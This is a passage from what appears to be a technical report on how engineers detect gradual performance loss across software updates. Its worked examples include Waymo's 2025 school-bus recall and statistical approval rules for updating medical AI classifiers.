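Continuations also take computing time. Simulating a thousand disagreements for ten seconds each, with two versions and twenty random seeds, takes about 111 hours of simulated driving. If the policies work directly from camera images, the simulator must generate a realistic view for every new position. It must also start each policy with the right internal memory, because a policy whose memory includes a pedestrian behind the van may act differently from one that has just been switched on.

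VAAFO does something similar while the car is driving. The virtual car can move away from the real one, so its software converts the positions of detected objects to the virtual car's viewpoint. This works less well the further the two cars separate, because the real car's sensors can't detect objects visible only from the virtual car's position, and other road users respond to the real car. Wang therefore limits each virtual car's *lifetime* and uses a *birth cycle* to set how often a new one starts from the real car's state.

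With a lifetime of five seconds and a new virtual car every second, the computer would have to simulate five virtual cars at once. A shorter lifetime would keep each car's surroundings more accurate but hide slow effects. If v0 drifts 17 cm per second toward the edge of the lane, a virtual car that lasts two seconds will drift only 34 cm before the software replaces it.

### Estimating performance from another policy's drives

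*Off-policy estimation* uses statistics, rather than a simulator, to estimate how one policy would perform from records of drives that another policy controlled. The simplest method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to drives in which the controlling policy, here v30, acted as the other policy, v0, would have. For each decision, engineers divide the probability that v0 would have chosen the recorded action by the probability that v30 chose it. They multiply these ratios to get the drive's weight. If the probabilities are correct and v30 has some chance of taking every action that v0 might take, the weighted average of the drives' results is correct in expectation.

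However, high variance can make the estimate useless. Suppose v30 passes a stopped vehicle 90% of the time and otherwise waits, while v0 would pass 80% of the time. Each recorded pass multiplies a drive's weight by 0.89, and each wait doubles it. After fifty such decisions, a few drives with many waits dominate the average. Ten thousand recorded drives then provide about as much information as fifty drives with v0 in control. With a hundred decisions per drive, they provide less information than one drive with v0 in control.

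Many driving policies don't choose actions at random. If v0 would always wait in a situation where v30 always passes, the records contain no drive in which v30 waited, so weighting them can't give an estimate of what waiting would have led to. An operator could make v30 choose at random between two safe actions, such as two following distances, but could hardly do so in the dangerous situations that matter most. More elaborate methods add a learned model that predicts the outcomes of untried actions. These methods usually have lower variance, but in situations where v30 never does what v0 would do, their estimates depend entirely on the model.

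### Running an old policy on new sensors

A fixed reference also becomes harder to run as the cars change. Suppose v0 learned to drive with eight cameras, and the 2029 cars have eleven, with higher resolution and different positions. v0 can't use these images directly. If engineers convert them poorly, v0 may act strangely, and the log will show a large baseline divergence caused by the conversion.

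The cleanest solution is to keep the old cameras on a few cars. Engineers can then run v0 on the old cameras while v30 drives with the new ones, although the sample will be small and spare parts will eventually run out. They can also convert the new images to the old format for the whole fleet. Stocco and colleagues used a neural network to translate real images of their track into simulated ones. They reported that steering errors on the original and translated images differed negligibly in 55% to 84% of drives, depending on the steering network and its training data. Such a converter would become part of the reference policy, so engineers would have to freeze it along with v0.

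Engineers can measure the converter's effect using cars that carry both sets of cameras. They run v0 once on the old images and once on the converted ones, and count how often its decisions differ. If they differ in 1% of situations, that difference adds to the noise floor, and a 1.5% disagreement between v0 and v30 on converted images is weak evidence of a change in the software.

Another option is to give v0's planner a list of the vehicles and pedestrians that v30's perception software detects, instead of camera images. The planner can then run on almost any car, but the comparison no longer covers perception. If v30 fails to detect a cyclist, the cyclist will be missing from both planners' inputs, and both may plan to drive on.

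When v0, the first approved version, can no longer run, the operator needs a new reference. Suppose v15 works with both the old and new cameras. Before retiring the old cameras, engineers find that v0 and v15 disagree in 2% of situations, and later they find that v15 and v30 disagree in 3%. If both rates apply to the same mix of situations, v0 and v30 disagree in between 1% and 5%. Each further change of reference widens this range, so operators who want to know how much the current version differs from v0 should change the reference as rarely as they can.

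## Waymo's August 2025 release and the school-bus recall

In August 2025, Waymo released driving software that made some of its driverless taxis pass stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and an older feature, meant to keep the cars out of the way of buses, responded badly to the new predictions. Because Waymo traced the behavior to this one release, the case shows how changing one part of a controller can alter what another part does, and how long people took to notice.

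### An old feature with new predictions

Waymo reported the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, a stop sign on the side of the bus. Waymo's cars correctly slowed or stopped for the bus. In some cases, the software then classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way while the bus was still showing its signals.

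Earlier releases already had the feature for clearing the way. The behavior first appeared with the August 20, 2025 release, whose new prediction method sometimes caused the software to incorrectly identify the car as being in the way.

This can happen without any change to the older feature. As an invented example, suppose the feature moves the car whenever the software estimates at least an 80% chance that a bus is waiting to pull away. For a bus that is still loading, the old prediction method gives 70%, so the car stays put, but the new method gives 85%, so the car drives off. The new method may still be more accurate on average, for instance because it is better at predicting city buses, so a test of the predictions alone could show an improvement.

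Waymo's fix made the software prioritize staying stopped for a school bus with active signals over clearing the way. The recall report doesn't mention a return to the old prediction method.

### From the first event to the recall

The main dates, all in 2025, come from the recall report, except for the opening of NHTSA's inquiry.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Waymo releases the software with the new prediction method |
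| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| September 22 | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts |
| September 25 | First of 12 citations that Waymo links to the behavior |
| October | Engineers find the cause while studying a rise in the rate at which cars passed school buses |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to deploy a hotfix, a correction outside the normal release schedule |
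| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages |
| November 14 | Last of the 12 citations |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall report, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last installation of the hotfix. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles over that period. Waymo reported no collisions related to the behavior.

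A rise in the rate of a rare event takes time to detect. If Waymo cars under earlier releases passed a stopped school bus once every two weeks on average, three or more such events in two weeks would still happen by chance about 8% of the time, and four or more about 2% of the time. Engineers who reacted to every cluster of three would investigate many false alarms, but waiting for stronger evidence would keep the release on the road longer.

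NHTSA opened its inquiry after learning of the problem from a media report, which showed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around the front of a stopped school bus, near children who were getting off. The Atlanta incident happened on September 22, the same date as the first event in the recall report, but neither NHTSA nor Waymo says they are the same event, and the descriptions differ. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo gave another explanation for the Atlanta case, saying the car had approached from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible.

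Counts of school-bus violations probably include violations with several causes. By late November, the Austin school district in Texas had documented 19 violations, while Waymo linked only 12 citations across all cities to the defect. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the Atlanta schools had counted nine since May 2025, so their count began before the August release. The recall report says the event rate rose but gives neither the old rate nor the new one.

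In a November 24 email from NHTSA's defects office, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had developed a software fix and whether it planned a recall. By then, every affected car had been running the hotfix for at least a week.

### Violations after the hotfix

The Austin district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the hotfix, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until November 17. Waymo refused the district's request to suspend service while children were traveling to and from school.

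In early December, the district lent Waymo seven school buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour parking-lot test with two of its cars. A district official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*).

The best-documented later case, on January 12, 2026, had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road. The car sent a prompt to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the cars, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", although the bus had its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The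 car then drove on. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

The NTSB has not published a probable cause. When it opened the investigation in January 2026, it expected to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. On the preliminary account, the car stayed stopped until a person gave it wrong information, so this was probably not the August defect returning. The incident shows that the controller's behavior depends on more than the software in the car. If Waymo changed the wording of the prompt or the agents' training, the cars could behave differently with the same software. A comparison between versions would need to hold the agents' answers fixed or test the agents as part of the system.

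In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA said that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo finished installing the hotfix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

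Most incidents came after the hotfix, but this doesn't by itself show that the hotfix failed, because the period after it was longer. If incidents had been spread evenly over the eight weeks before November 17 and the nineteen weeks from then until the end of March, about 70% would fall in the second period. If 55% did, the weekly rate would have roughly halved. The actual split is not public because NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). A fair comparison would also need the number of school buses the cars met in each period. The hotfix did not end the violations, but the later ones may have had other causes, which NHTSA is now investigating.

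### Release review in the recall filings

Waymo's recall filings describe parts of its process for reviewing releases. The Field Safety Committee examines events on the road and can order a hotfix or restrict where the cars drive. The Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall. The school-bus hotfix had to pass validation before Waymo installed it in stages, but the recall report doesn't describe the tests or the criteria for passing them.

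NHTSA asked Waymo for much of this information in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated December 3. The agency requested the measures and criteria that Waymo uses to assess safety, with their values, and every relevant change since March 4, 2020. For each change, Waymo had to give the software version before and after and say whether it had withdrawn the older one. Waymo also had to state the exact version in control during each incident and how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. With complete answers, NHTSA could calculate a violation rate for each version and compare it with that of any earlier version.

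Before deciding on the recall, the Safety Board also reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo says its cars do so less often than people. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether a new release is worse than the previous one. Suppose human drivers illegally pass 20 of every 1,000 stopped school buses, the July release passes 1 and the August release passes 5. The August release would pass buses a quarter as often as human drivers, but five times as often as the July release. An approval rule that only required the cars to do better than human drivers would still accept it.

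A second recall, in 2026, involved a defect that Waymo did not tie to any one release. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. Six events in Phoenix in April led Waymo to restrict freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. Waymo decided on a recall on June 8 and updated all its driverless cars between June 16 and June 29.

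As with the school buses, the software prioritized wrongly, here by giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. In some cases it also failed to recognize the construction zone. The recall covers 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation system and production dates from March 2022 to May 2026. Those dates don't prove that the defect was there from the start, and the report doesn't give a start date for the behavior. If the defect was there from the start, comparing the current version with v0 would show no change, because both would drive into the construction zone. To find it, engineers would need to test against a fixed requirement, such as staying out of closed lanes.

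### Analysis: what each instrument could have shown

The recall report doesn't list the tests the August release passed before deployment, so we have to infer from Waymo's description of the defect what the three instruments could have shown.

A frozen scenario suite with a stopped school bus might still have missed the defect. The cars stopped or slowed down at first, so a scenario that ended once the car stopped would have recorded a pass. The scenario would have to continue until the bus retracted its stop arm, and include whatever caused the software to determine that the car was in the way. The simulated bus would also have to move and signal realistically enough to produce the same predictions as a real one.

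If the defect appeared in 1% of realistic encounters, engineers would need about 300 varied runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or about 3,000 if it appeared in 0.1%. They could find it in fewer runs by searching for failures, for example by varying how long the bus waits and where the car stops.

Shadow mode is well suited to detecting this defect. If the previous release had been driving while the August candidate ran in shadow, the car would have stayed stopped for the bus while the candidate planned to drive on. The usual weakness of open-loop comparison hardly matters here, because the error is in the first action on which the two versions differ. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. If the candidate had planned to drive on in 0.1% of 2,000 weekly encounters, the log would have contained about two disagreements a week.

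A rule that flagged any plan to move past an extended stop arm would have separated those two from the harmless disagreements. The events of January 12 would be harder to test in shadow mode, because if the shadow policy sends a question to a remote agent, the comparison can't continue unless someone answers it.

An average divergence over all driving would almost certainly have missed the defect. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, two million miles is about 480 million seconds of driving. Two ten-second disagreements would make up about one part in 24 million of that time, far below the effect of ordinary changes in steering and speed. The same two disagreements would be 0.1% of encounters with stopped school buses. But engineers would have to choose that category in advance, and they might not think of it when the update concerns prediction.

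The August release behaved differently from the release just before it, so step divergence, measured in the right situations, would have been enough to detect the change without a comparison with v0. The recall shows one update interacting badly with older code. It does not prove that Waymo's software drifted slowly over many updates, or show whether a fixed reference policy would catch changes that step comparisons miss.

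### Making the cars more assertive

Waymo has also changed its cars' driving style on purpose, through regular updates. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Waymo senior director of product management Chris Ludwick said the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to serve more of San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. For example, the cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would.

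Bindley's evidence of the change is mostly anecdotal. A frequent passenger used to avoid taking Waymos downtown, where one had been stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now finds they maneuver as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass other cars very closely. A pedestrian noticed a Waymo accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. Police in San Bruno stopped another for an illegal U-turn. These cases can't show how common the behavior is, or how much of it Waymo intended.

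In its published crash statistics, Waymo reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers did. This figure is relevant to whether assertive driving is safe, but two releases with the same crash rate can keep very different distances from pedestrians. Bindley's article contains no measurement of driving style from one release to the next.

The recall report attributes the behavior around school buses to the new prediction method and says that the feature that misfired already existed. The report doesn't support blaming the recall on the push for assertiveness, although the feature is also meant to keep the car from being a nuisance to other traffic.

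The assertiveness change fits the pattern of small steps in one direction better than the recall does, because Waymo was deliberately making the cars more assertive. If each release shortened the wait behind a stopped truck by 5%, a wait of 60 seconds would fall to about 22 seconds after twenty updates. The shorter wait may be better for traffic, and Waymo may have intended it. Waymo may instead have made most of the change in two or three large steps. Its engineers could find out which happened by running the archived releases on the same stopped-truck scenarios.

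## How approval rules let small losses add up

Waymo's criteria for approving a release are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they would stop a series of small losses. Biostatisticians have studied this question for approval rules that can be written down in full. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019, published in *Biometrics* in 2021), Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated a manufacturer that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic program, and compared several rules for accepting them. The results depended heavily on which earlier version a candidate had to match.

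### Bio-creep in drug trials

The problem first arose in drug testing. When a good treatment already exists, researchers often compare a new drug with it instead of with a placebo. A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether the new drug is worse than the standard one by less than a set amount, the non-inferiority margin. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, US and European guidance limits this margin to the smaller of two amounts. One is the largest loss that still preserves enough of the standard drug's effect, typically at least half, and the other is the smallest difference that matters clinically.

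Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe *bio-creep* as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials. Suppose drug A prevents 40 more strokes per 1,000 patients than a placebo, and each trial's margin allows a new drug to lose half of its comparator's effect. In the worst case, drug B prevents 20 strokes, C prevents 10 and D prevents 5. All three trials succeed, but D has lost seven-eighths of A's effect. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on placebo-controlled trials, not only on an earlier comparison between two drugs. If regulators compared every new drug with A and allowed it to prevent at most 20 fewer strokes per 1,000 patients, C would fail.

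Flaws in a trial can make small losses add up faster. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from the intended 2.5% to as much as 8–10%. Switching makes the two groups more alike, which hides the difference the trial is meant to detect. Random errors in the reference diagnoses would have a similar effect on a comparison of two software versions.

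*Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that the comparator also needs good evidence behind it. If v0 was approved on weak evidence, showing that a later version matches it does not prove much.

### The margin applied to software

Feng and colleagues adapted the non-inferiority margin to programs that classify patients as having a disease or not. Their two measures were *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients the program identifies, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version v′ is *acceptable* relative to an earlier version v if it meets two conditions:

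m(v′) ≥ m(v) − ε on every measure m, and m(v′) > m(v) on at least one

Here ε is the margin, which they set at 0.05 for both measures. One of their examples is ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and had a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.89 when tested. An update that scored 0.90 and 0.86 would be acceptable, but one that scored 0.80 and 0.95 would not, because its sensitivity falls by more than the margin. An update that scored 0.86 and 0.88 would also be unacceptable, because it improves neither measure.

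With a margin of zero, the rule would reject any update that traded a small loss in one measure for a large gain in the other, including some updates that doctors would want. But the rule doesn't require the gain to be as large as the loss, so an update may give up 0.05 in sensitivity to gain 0.001 in specificity.

A manufacturer can propose worse versions without meaning to. It may want a simpler or cheaper program that uses fewer measurements, or it may repeatedly fit its models too closely to the training data. Feng and colleagues add that manufacturers have sometimes changed products for commercial reasons, such as making it harder for competitors to compare their own products against them.

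### Twenty acceptable updates

Suppose each update lowers one of two measures by 0.025 and raises the other by 0.0125, with the measure that falls alternating from one update to the next. Each update is acceptable compared with the previous version, because the loss is half the margin and the other measure improves. The table shows the total change since v0.

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Compared with the previous version | Compared with v0 |
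|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | −0.025 | +0.0125 | Passes | Passes |
| v2 | −0.0125 | −0.0125 | Passes | Fails |
| v3 | −0.0375 | 0 | Passes | Fails |
| v4 | −0.025 | −0.025 | Passes | Fails |
| v7 | −0.0625 | −0.025 | Passes | Fails |
| v20 | −0.125 | −0.125 | Passes | Fails |

Each pair of updates lowers both measures by 0.0125, so ten pairs lower them by 0.125. A program that started with ContaCT's sensitivity of 0.87 would end at 0.745, and the share of blocked arteries it missed would almost double, from 13% to 25.5%.

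The comparison with v0 fails at v2 because v2 is worse on both measures, even though both losses are well within the margin. If the rule had required only non-inferiority, and not also an improvement on at least one measure, the comparison would first have failed at v7.

A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before would not catch the accumulated loss by using larger samples. Each step is in fact acceptable by that comparison, so more data would only make its approval more certain.

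### The approval rules

In the simulations, the manufacturer proposes a version at each time point while data on new patients, with their true diagnoses, keep arriving. The rules test a candidate only on data collected after its proposal, so the developer can't have fitted it to the test data. Feng and colleagues compared three simple rules:

- *Blind* approves everything.
- *Reset* tests each candidate against the last approved version.
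- *Baseline* tests each candidate against the first approved version, v0.

Reset and Baseline run each test at a level of 0.05, so an unacceptable candidate has at most a 5% chance of passing. Neither rule limits how many errors accumulate over many tests.

The fourth rule, *BAC*, does. Its name stands for *bad approval count*, where a bad approval is one that is unacceptable relative to any previously approved version. The rule limits the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window of W time points:

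BAC(T) = E[number of bad approvals from time T − W to time T] ≤ α

Feng and colleagues used a window of 15 time points and a limit α of 0.2.

A candidate has to pass a test against every approved version, starting with the oldest, and testing stops at the first failure. If a candidate is unacceptable relative to several earlier versions, it can't be approved without first passing the test against the oldest of them. One error level therefore covers the whole sequence without being divided among the tests, which preserves statistical power. If versions generally improve, the oldest is also the easiest to beat, so a good candidate is unlikely to fail the first test.

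A candidate that doesn't pass at once can wait, usually for five time points, while more data arrive. Repeated checks make it more likely that a candidate will pass by chance, so the rule spreads the candidate's error level over the checks. If another version is approved in the meantime, the candidate must also pass a test against that version.

The rule has an *error budget*: the levels of the test sequences in a window may add up to at most 0.2. Split evenly over 15 proposals, this gives each a level of about 0.013, roughly a quarter of the level that Reset uses. When a test sequence leaves the window, its level can be used again for new tests. With an infinite window, no level could ever be reused, and eventually the rule could hardly approve any update.

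### Moving the benchmark forward

The fifth rule, *BABR* (for *bad approval and benchmark ratios*), gives a manufacturer more room for error if its product is demonstrably improving. It uses the same approval tests as BAC, but also keeps a *benchmark*, which starts as v0. An approved version replaces the benchmark only if tests show that it is superior, meaning at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, with no margin. The limit then applies to a ratio:

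E[number of bad approvals] / E[1 + number of new benchmarks] ≤ α

Both counts cover the same window. Each new benchmark therefore adds 0.2 to the budget, so a manufacturer with two benchmarks in the current window can use up to 0.6. A second budget of the same kind limits how often the rule accepts a false benchmark.

Feng and colleagues divided by the number of benchmarks rather than the number of approvals, because a manufacturer could easily inflate the number of approvals. Suppose one version scores 0.80 on sensitivity and 0.78 on specificity, and another scores 0.78 and 0.80. Each is acceptable relative to the other, so the manufacturer could switch between them indefinitely and gain an approval each time. Switching would add no benchmarks, because neither version is superior.

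In the series of twenty updates, no version would replace v0 as the benchmark, because none matches or beats v0 on both measures. Apart from errors in the tests, each new benchmark is at least as good as the last on everything measured, so replacing the benchmark doesn't hide earlier losses. The new benchmark may still differ in unmeasured ways, so engineers who update a performance benchmark would need to keep v0 to measure baseline divergence.

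### What happened in the simulations

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. One covered 200 time points and used the pattern of losses and gains worked through above. Another covered 100 time points, and its proposed versions improved for the first 15, then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten. The table gives the highest average number of bad approvals in any window and the sensitivity of the version in use at the end. Specificity was nearly the same.

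| Rule | Steady decline: bad approvals | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 |
| Blind | Not reported | Not reported | 15.00 | 0.711 |
| Reset | 1.18 | 0.715 | 0.02 | 0.801 |
| Baseline | 0.06 | 0.779 | 6.30 | 0.749 |
| BAC | 0 | 0.778 | 0 | 0.799 |
| BABR | 0 | 0.777 | 0 | 0.799 |

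In the steady decline, Reset approved about nine updates and lost about 0.07 on each measure. It probably approved so few in 200 time points because a gain of 0.0125 is hard to confirm statistically. BAC and BABR approved about one update each. This matches the hand calculation, in which v1 is acceptable relative to v0 but v2 is not.

When performance rose and then fell, Baseline did the worst of the rules that test candidates. It approved about 42 updates, many of them bad. Suppose v0 has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.70 and a later version reaches 0.80 on both. Baseline approves a candidate that scores 0.72 on both because it beats v0, and patients lose most of the improvement. Reset would reject the candidate because it is worse than the current version on both.

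The two simple rules therefore ranked in opposite order in the two simulations, and a regulator can't know in advance which history a product will have. Comparing only with the previous version sets no limit on the total loss. Comparing only with v0 sets a limit but allows a manufacturer to lose every later improvement. BAC avoids both problems by comparing with all approved versions. If its tests never made a mistake, no measure could fall more than 0.05 below the best value that any approved version had reached, however many updates followed.

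A zero in the table means that there were no bad approvals in 50 runs. The true chance of a bad approval in a given window could still be as high as about 0.06, at 95% confidence, which is well below the limit of 0.2.

The careful rules were slower to adopt good updates. In a third simulation, the manufacturer retrained a simple model as data accumulated over 40 time points. All the rules that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 0.95, compared with 0.57 for the program that never changed. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.92 under Blind, 0.84 under Reset and 0.83 under BAC and BABR. In a fourth simulation, every proposal improved both measures by 4% over the version in use. Average sensitivity over 20 time points was 0.79 under Blind, 0.77 under Reset, 0.76 under BABR and 0.75 under BAC. BABR's larger budget helped a little in this simulation because the product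 was improving fast enough to produce new benchmarks.

### A comparator that moves only at registration

China's medical device regulator, the NMPA, keeps the comparator fixed between registrations. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that a manufacturer who retrains a program on new data must compare the new version with the last registered one. If performance differs by a statistically significant amount, the change is major and the manufacturer must submit it for review. Otherwise the manufacturer handles the change itself. Ten minor retrainings in a row would all be compared with the same registered version, so their losses could not add up unnoticed the way they do under Reset.

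A rule based on statistical significance can miss a large loss when the test is small. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 85% and the manufacturer measures each version on a separate sample of 200 patients. The difference is not statistically significant (p is about 0.13), so the change would count as minor. A non-inferiority test would instead require the manufacturer to show that the loss is within the margin, which it can't do with too little data.

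### Where the guarantees stop

BAC and BABR assume that the patients and the data sources stay much the same. Feng and colleagues tested this assumption with proposed versions that were worse than the current one on average but whose performance rose and fell in a regular cycle. When all versions rose and fell together, the error rate barely changed. When the cycles were out of step, bad versions could look superior for a while, and BAC approved some of them. At the end of these runs, sensitivity was 0.63, compared with 0.77 for a program that never changed. Averaged over the whole period, the gap was smaller, 0.69 against 0.71. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using either rule.

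A cooling plant could easily fail that check, because a candidate tested from January to March may be better than v0 in cold weather and worse in July.

The study also covers classifiers, not controllers. Engineers can run every archived version of a classifier on the same patient's scan and score all the answers against one diagnosis. Only one version at a time can control a cooling plant, so to use BAC there, engineers would have to run the old versions in a simulator, and the guarantee would cover only the simulated conditions. Feng and colleagues mention a related difficulty with a blood test for cancer, whose results may change what patients and doctors do, making the true outcome impossible to measure. The study excludes programs that prescribe treatment.

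The rules also don't control errors indefinitely. A limit of 0.2 bad approvals per window permits two or three over 200 time points. A longer window would permit fewer, but would also delay or block more good updates. Feng and colleagues suggest that an automatic rule may not be enough alone. Human experts could do a full analysis every couple of years, and the manufacturer could use the automatic rule to deploy updates in between.

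The version the experts use as a baseline would matter as much as the one used in the rule. If every review made the current version the new baseline and discarded the older ones, the controller could lose up to 0.05 on a measure in each period, and five reviews over ten years could let through a total loss of 0.25. The experts could prevent this by comparing the current version with v0 and with the best version approved since.

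### Later work, to 2026

Feng later worked with researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was developing plans that let manufacturers specify future changes in advance. FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes their joint project, which began in December 2020. One aim was to approve updates that keep a program accurate as diseases and clinical practice change, a situation the bio-creep study mostly did not cover. Another was to test many small updates on one central dataset, because collecting new data for each would often be impractical. Reusing the data requires a correction for overfitting, and the project published a method for this in 2022.

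*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) requires evidence of a gain instead of tolerating a small loss. The method divides the labeled data into three parts, chooses the best candidate on two and tests it on the third, and repeats this so that each part is used once for testing. It accepts an update only if the lower end of the gain's uncertainty range exceeds a minimum. In five collections of datasets, when any apparent gain was enough for acceptance, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on separate data. With the stricter rule, the share was at most 1.7%. Very small gains were the least reliable. Of the updates that appeared to gain half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% were not real improvements.

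If every accepted update really improves a score, losses on that score can't add up, but other measures can still decline because the method tests one score at a time. A rule based only on specificity could accept ten updates in a row that each gained 0.0125 in specificity and lost 0.025 in sensitivity, for a total loss of 0.25 in sensitivity. Losses can also be missed when they occur outside the chosen test cases. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) used randomly drawn scenarios to test updates to a program that analyzes drug studies, and rejected twelve that raised the false positive rate at sample sizes outside the usual test grid.

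*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces the number of confirmed diagnoses needed to compare two versions. If both versions give the same answer in a case, they are both right or both wrong, so only the cases where they disagree can make one more accurate than the other. When two versions disagree in 0.5% of cases, their accuracy can't differ by more than half a percentage point, and a reviewer who tolerates a loss of one point can approve the update without any confirmed diagnoses. If they disagree more often, the reviewer needs diagnoses only for a sample of the disagreements. In tests on recorded data, 56% of harmless updates passed without any confirmed diagnoses. The comparisons that did need them used a median of 327, against 2,906 when the reviewer sampled all cases equally.

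The method also divides one error budget among an unlimited series of updates. The k-th update's share is proportional to 1/k², so the total stays finite. With a total budget of 5%, the first update gets about 3% and the thirtieth about 0.003%, so the thirtieth comparison needs roughly three times as much data as the first.

This rules out only false verdicts, although Balachandran says it rules out bio-creep. Each approval means that the new version is worse than its predecessor by less than the tolerance, here one percentage point. If thirty updates each lost half a point, all thirty approvals would be correct, but accuracy would be 15 points lower. To catch this, the method needs a second comparison, with v0. That comparison can use the same shortcut if v0 still runs in shadow mode. If v0 and v30 disagree in 4% of current cases, v30 can be at most four points less accurate than v0 across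 all current cases, whatever happened in the updates between them.

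## Certifying a series of updates against declared changes

A limit on how often two versions may disagree would stop small changes from adding up, but it would also block useful updates. If engineers retrain the cooling controller to supply colder air in heat waves, the new version has to act differently from the old one during them. Disagreement isn't the same as harm, and *RADE* treats it only as a reason to look closer. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes that developers state in advance where an update should change behavior. Only changes outside that region count against the update, whether they help or harm.

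### Declaring the change before training

The declared region is called a *change envelope*. It can be a fixed rule such as "questions about medicine", a written description that a fixed language model applies to each input, or a numerical score with a cutoff. Before training, the developer publishes a hash, a short code computed from the region's definition, so that nobody can redraw the region afterward. *Leakage* is the share of inputs outside the region on which the new version decides differently from the old one.

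The total disagreement between two versions then has two parts:

total disagreement = m · (change rate inside the region) + (1 − m) · leakage

Here m is the region's share of all inputs. In one of Usama and Qadir's experiments, the region covered 18.4% of inputs, and a medical update to the language model Qwen2.5-7B changed 22.1% of the decisions inside it. Even with no leakage, the two versions would disagree on 4.1% of inputs, so a 2% limit on total disagreement would reject the update because of its intended changes. A 5% limit would allow those changes, but it would also pass an update that changed 6% of decisions outside the region and none inside it.

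The hash prevents developers from drawing the region around the changes after training, which would give zero leakage. They could still declare every input in advance, so a leakage figure means little unless developers also report the region's size. An update that does nothing also has zero leakage, so engineers have to test separately whether the intended change happened.

### A test that needs no labels

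The operator can measure leakage without knowing which version's decision is right, by running the candidate in shadow mode beside the current version and recording whether their decisions differ on each input outside the region.

Suppose the limit on leakage is 2%, and the operator accepts a 5% chance of certifying an update that exceeds it. If the true leakage is exactly 2%, the chance of seeing no changes in 149 independent cases is 0.98 to the power 149, or just under 5%. An engineer who fixes the sample at 149 in advance and certifies the update only if nothing changed therefore stays within the accepted 5%.

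Engineers usually watch the results arrive, though, and stop when they look good, which gives them more chances to be misled. Usama and Qadir simulated this by recalculating an ordinary upper confidence limit every five cases, up to 20,000 cases. Checking repeatedly in this way certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly 2%, while calculating the same limit once, at the end, certified 4.4%.

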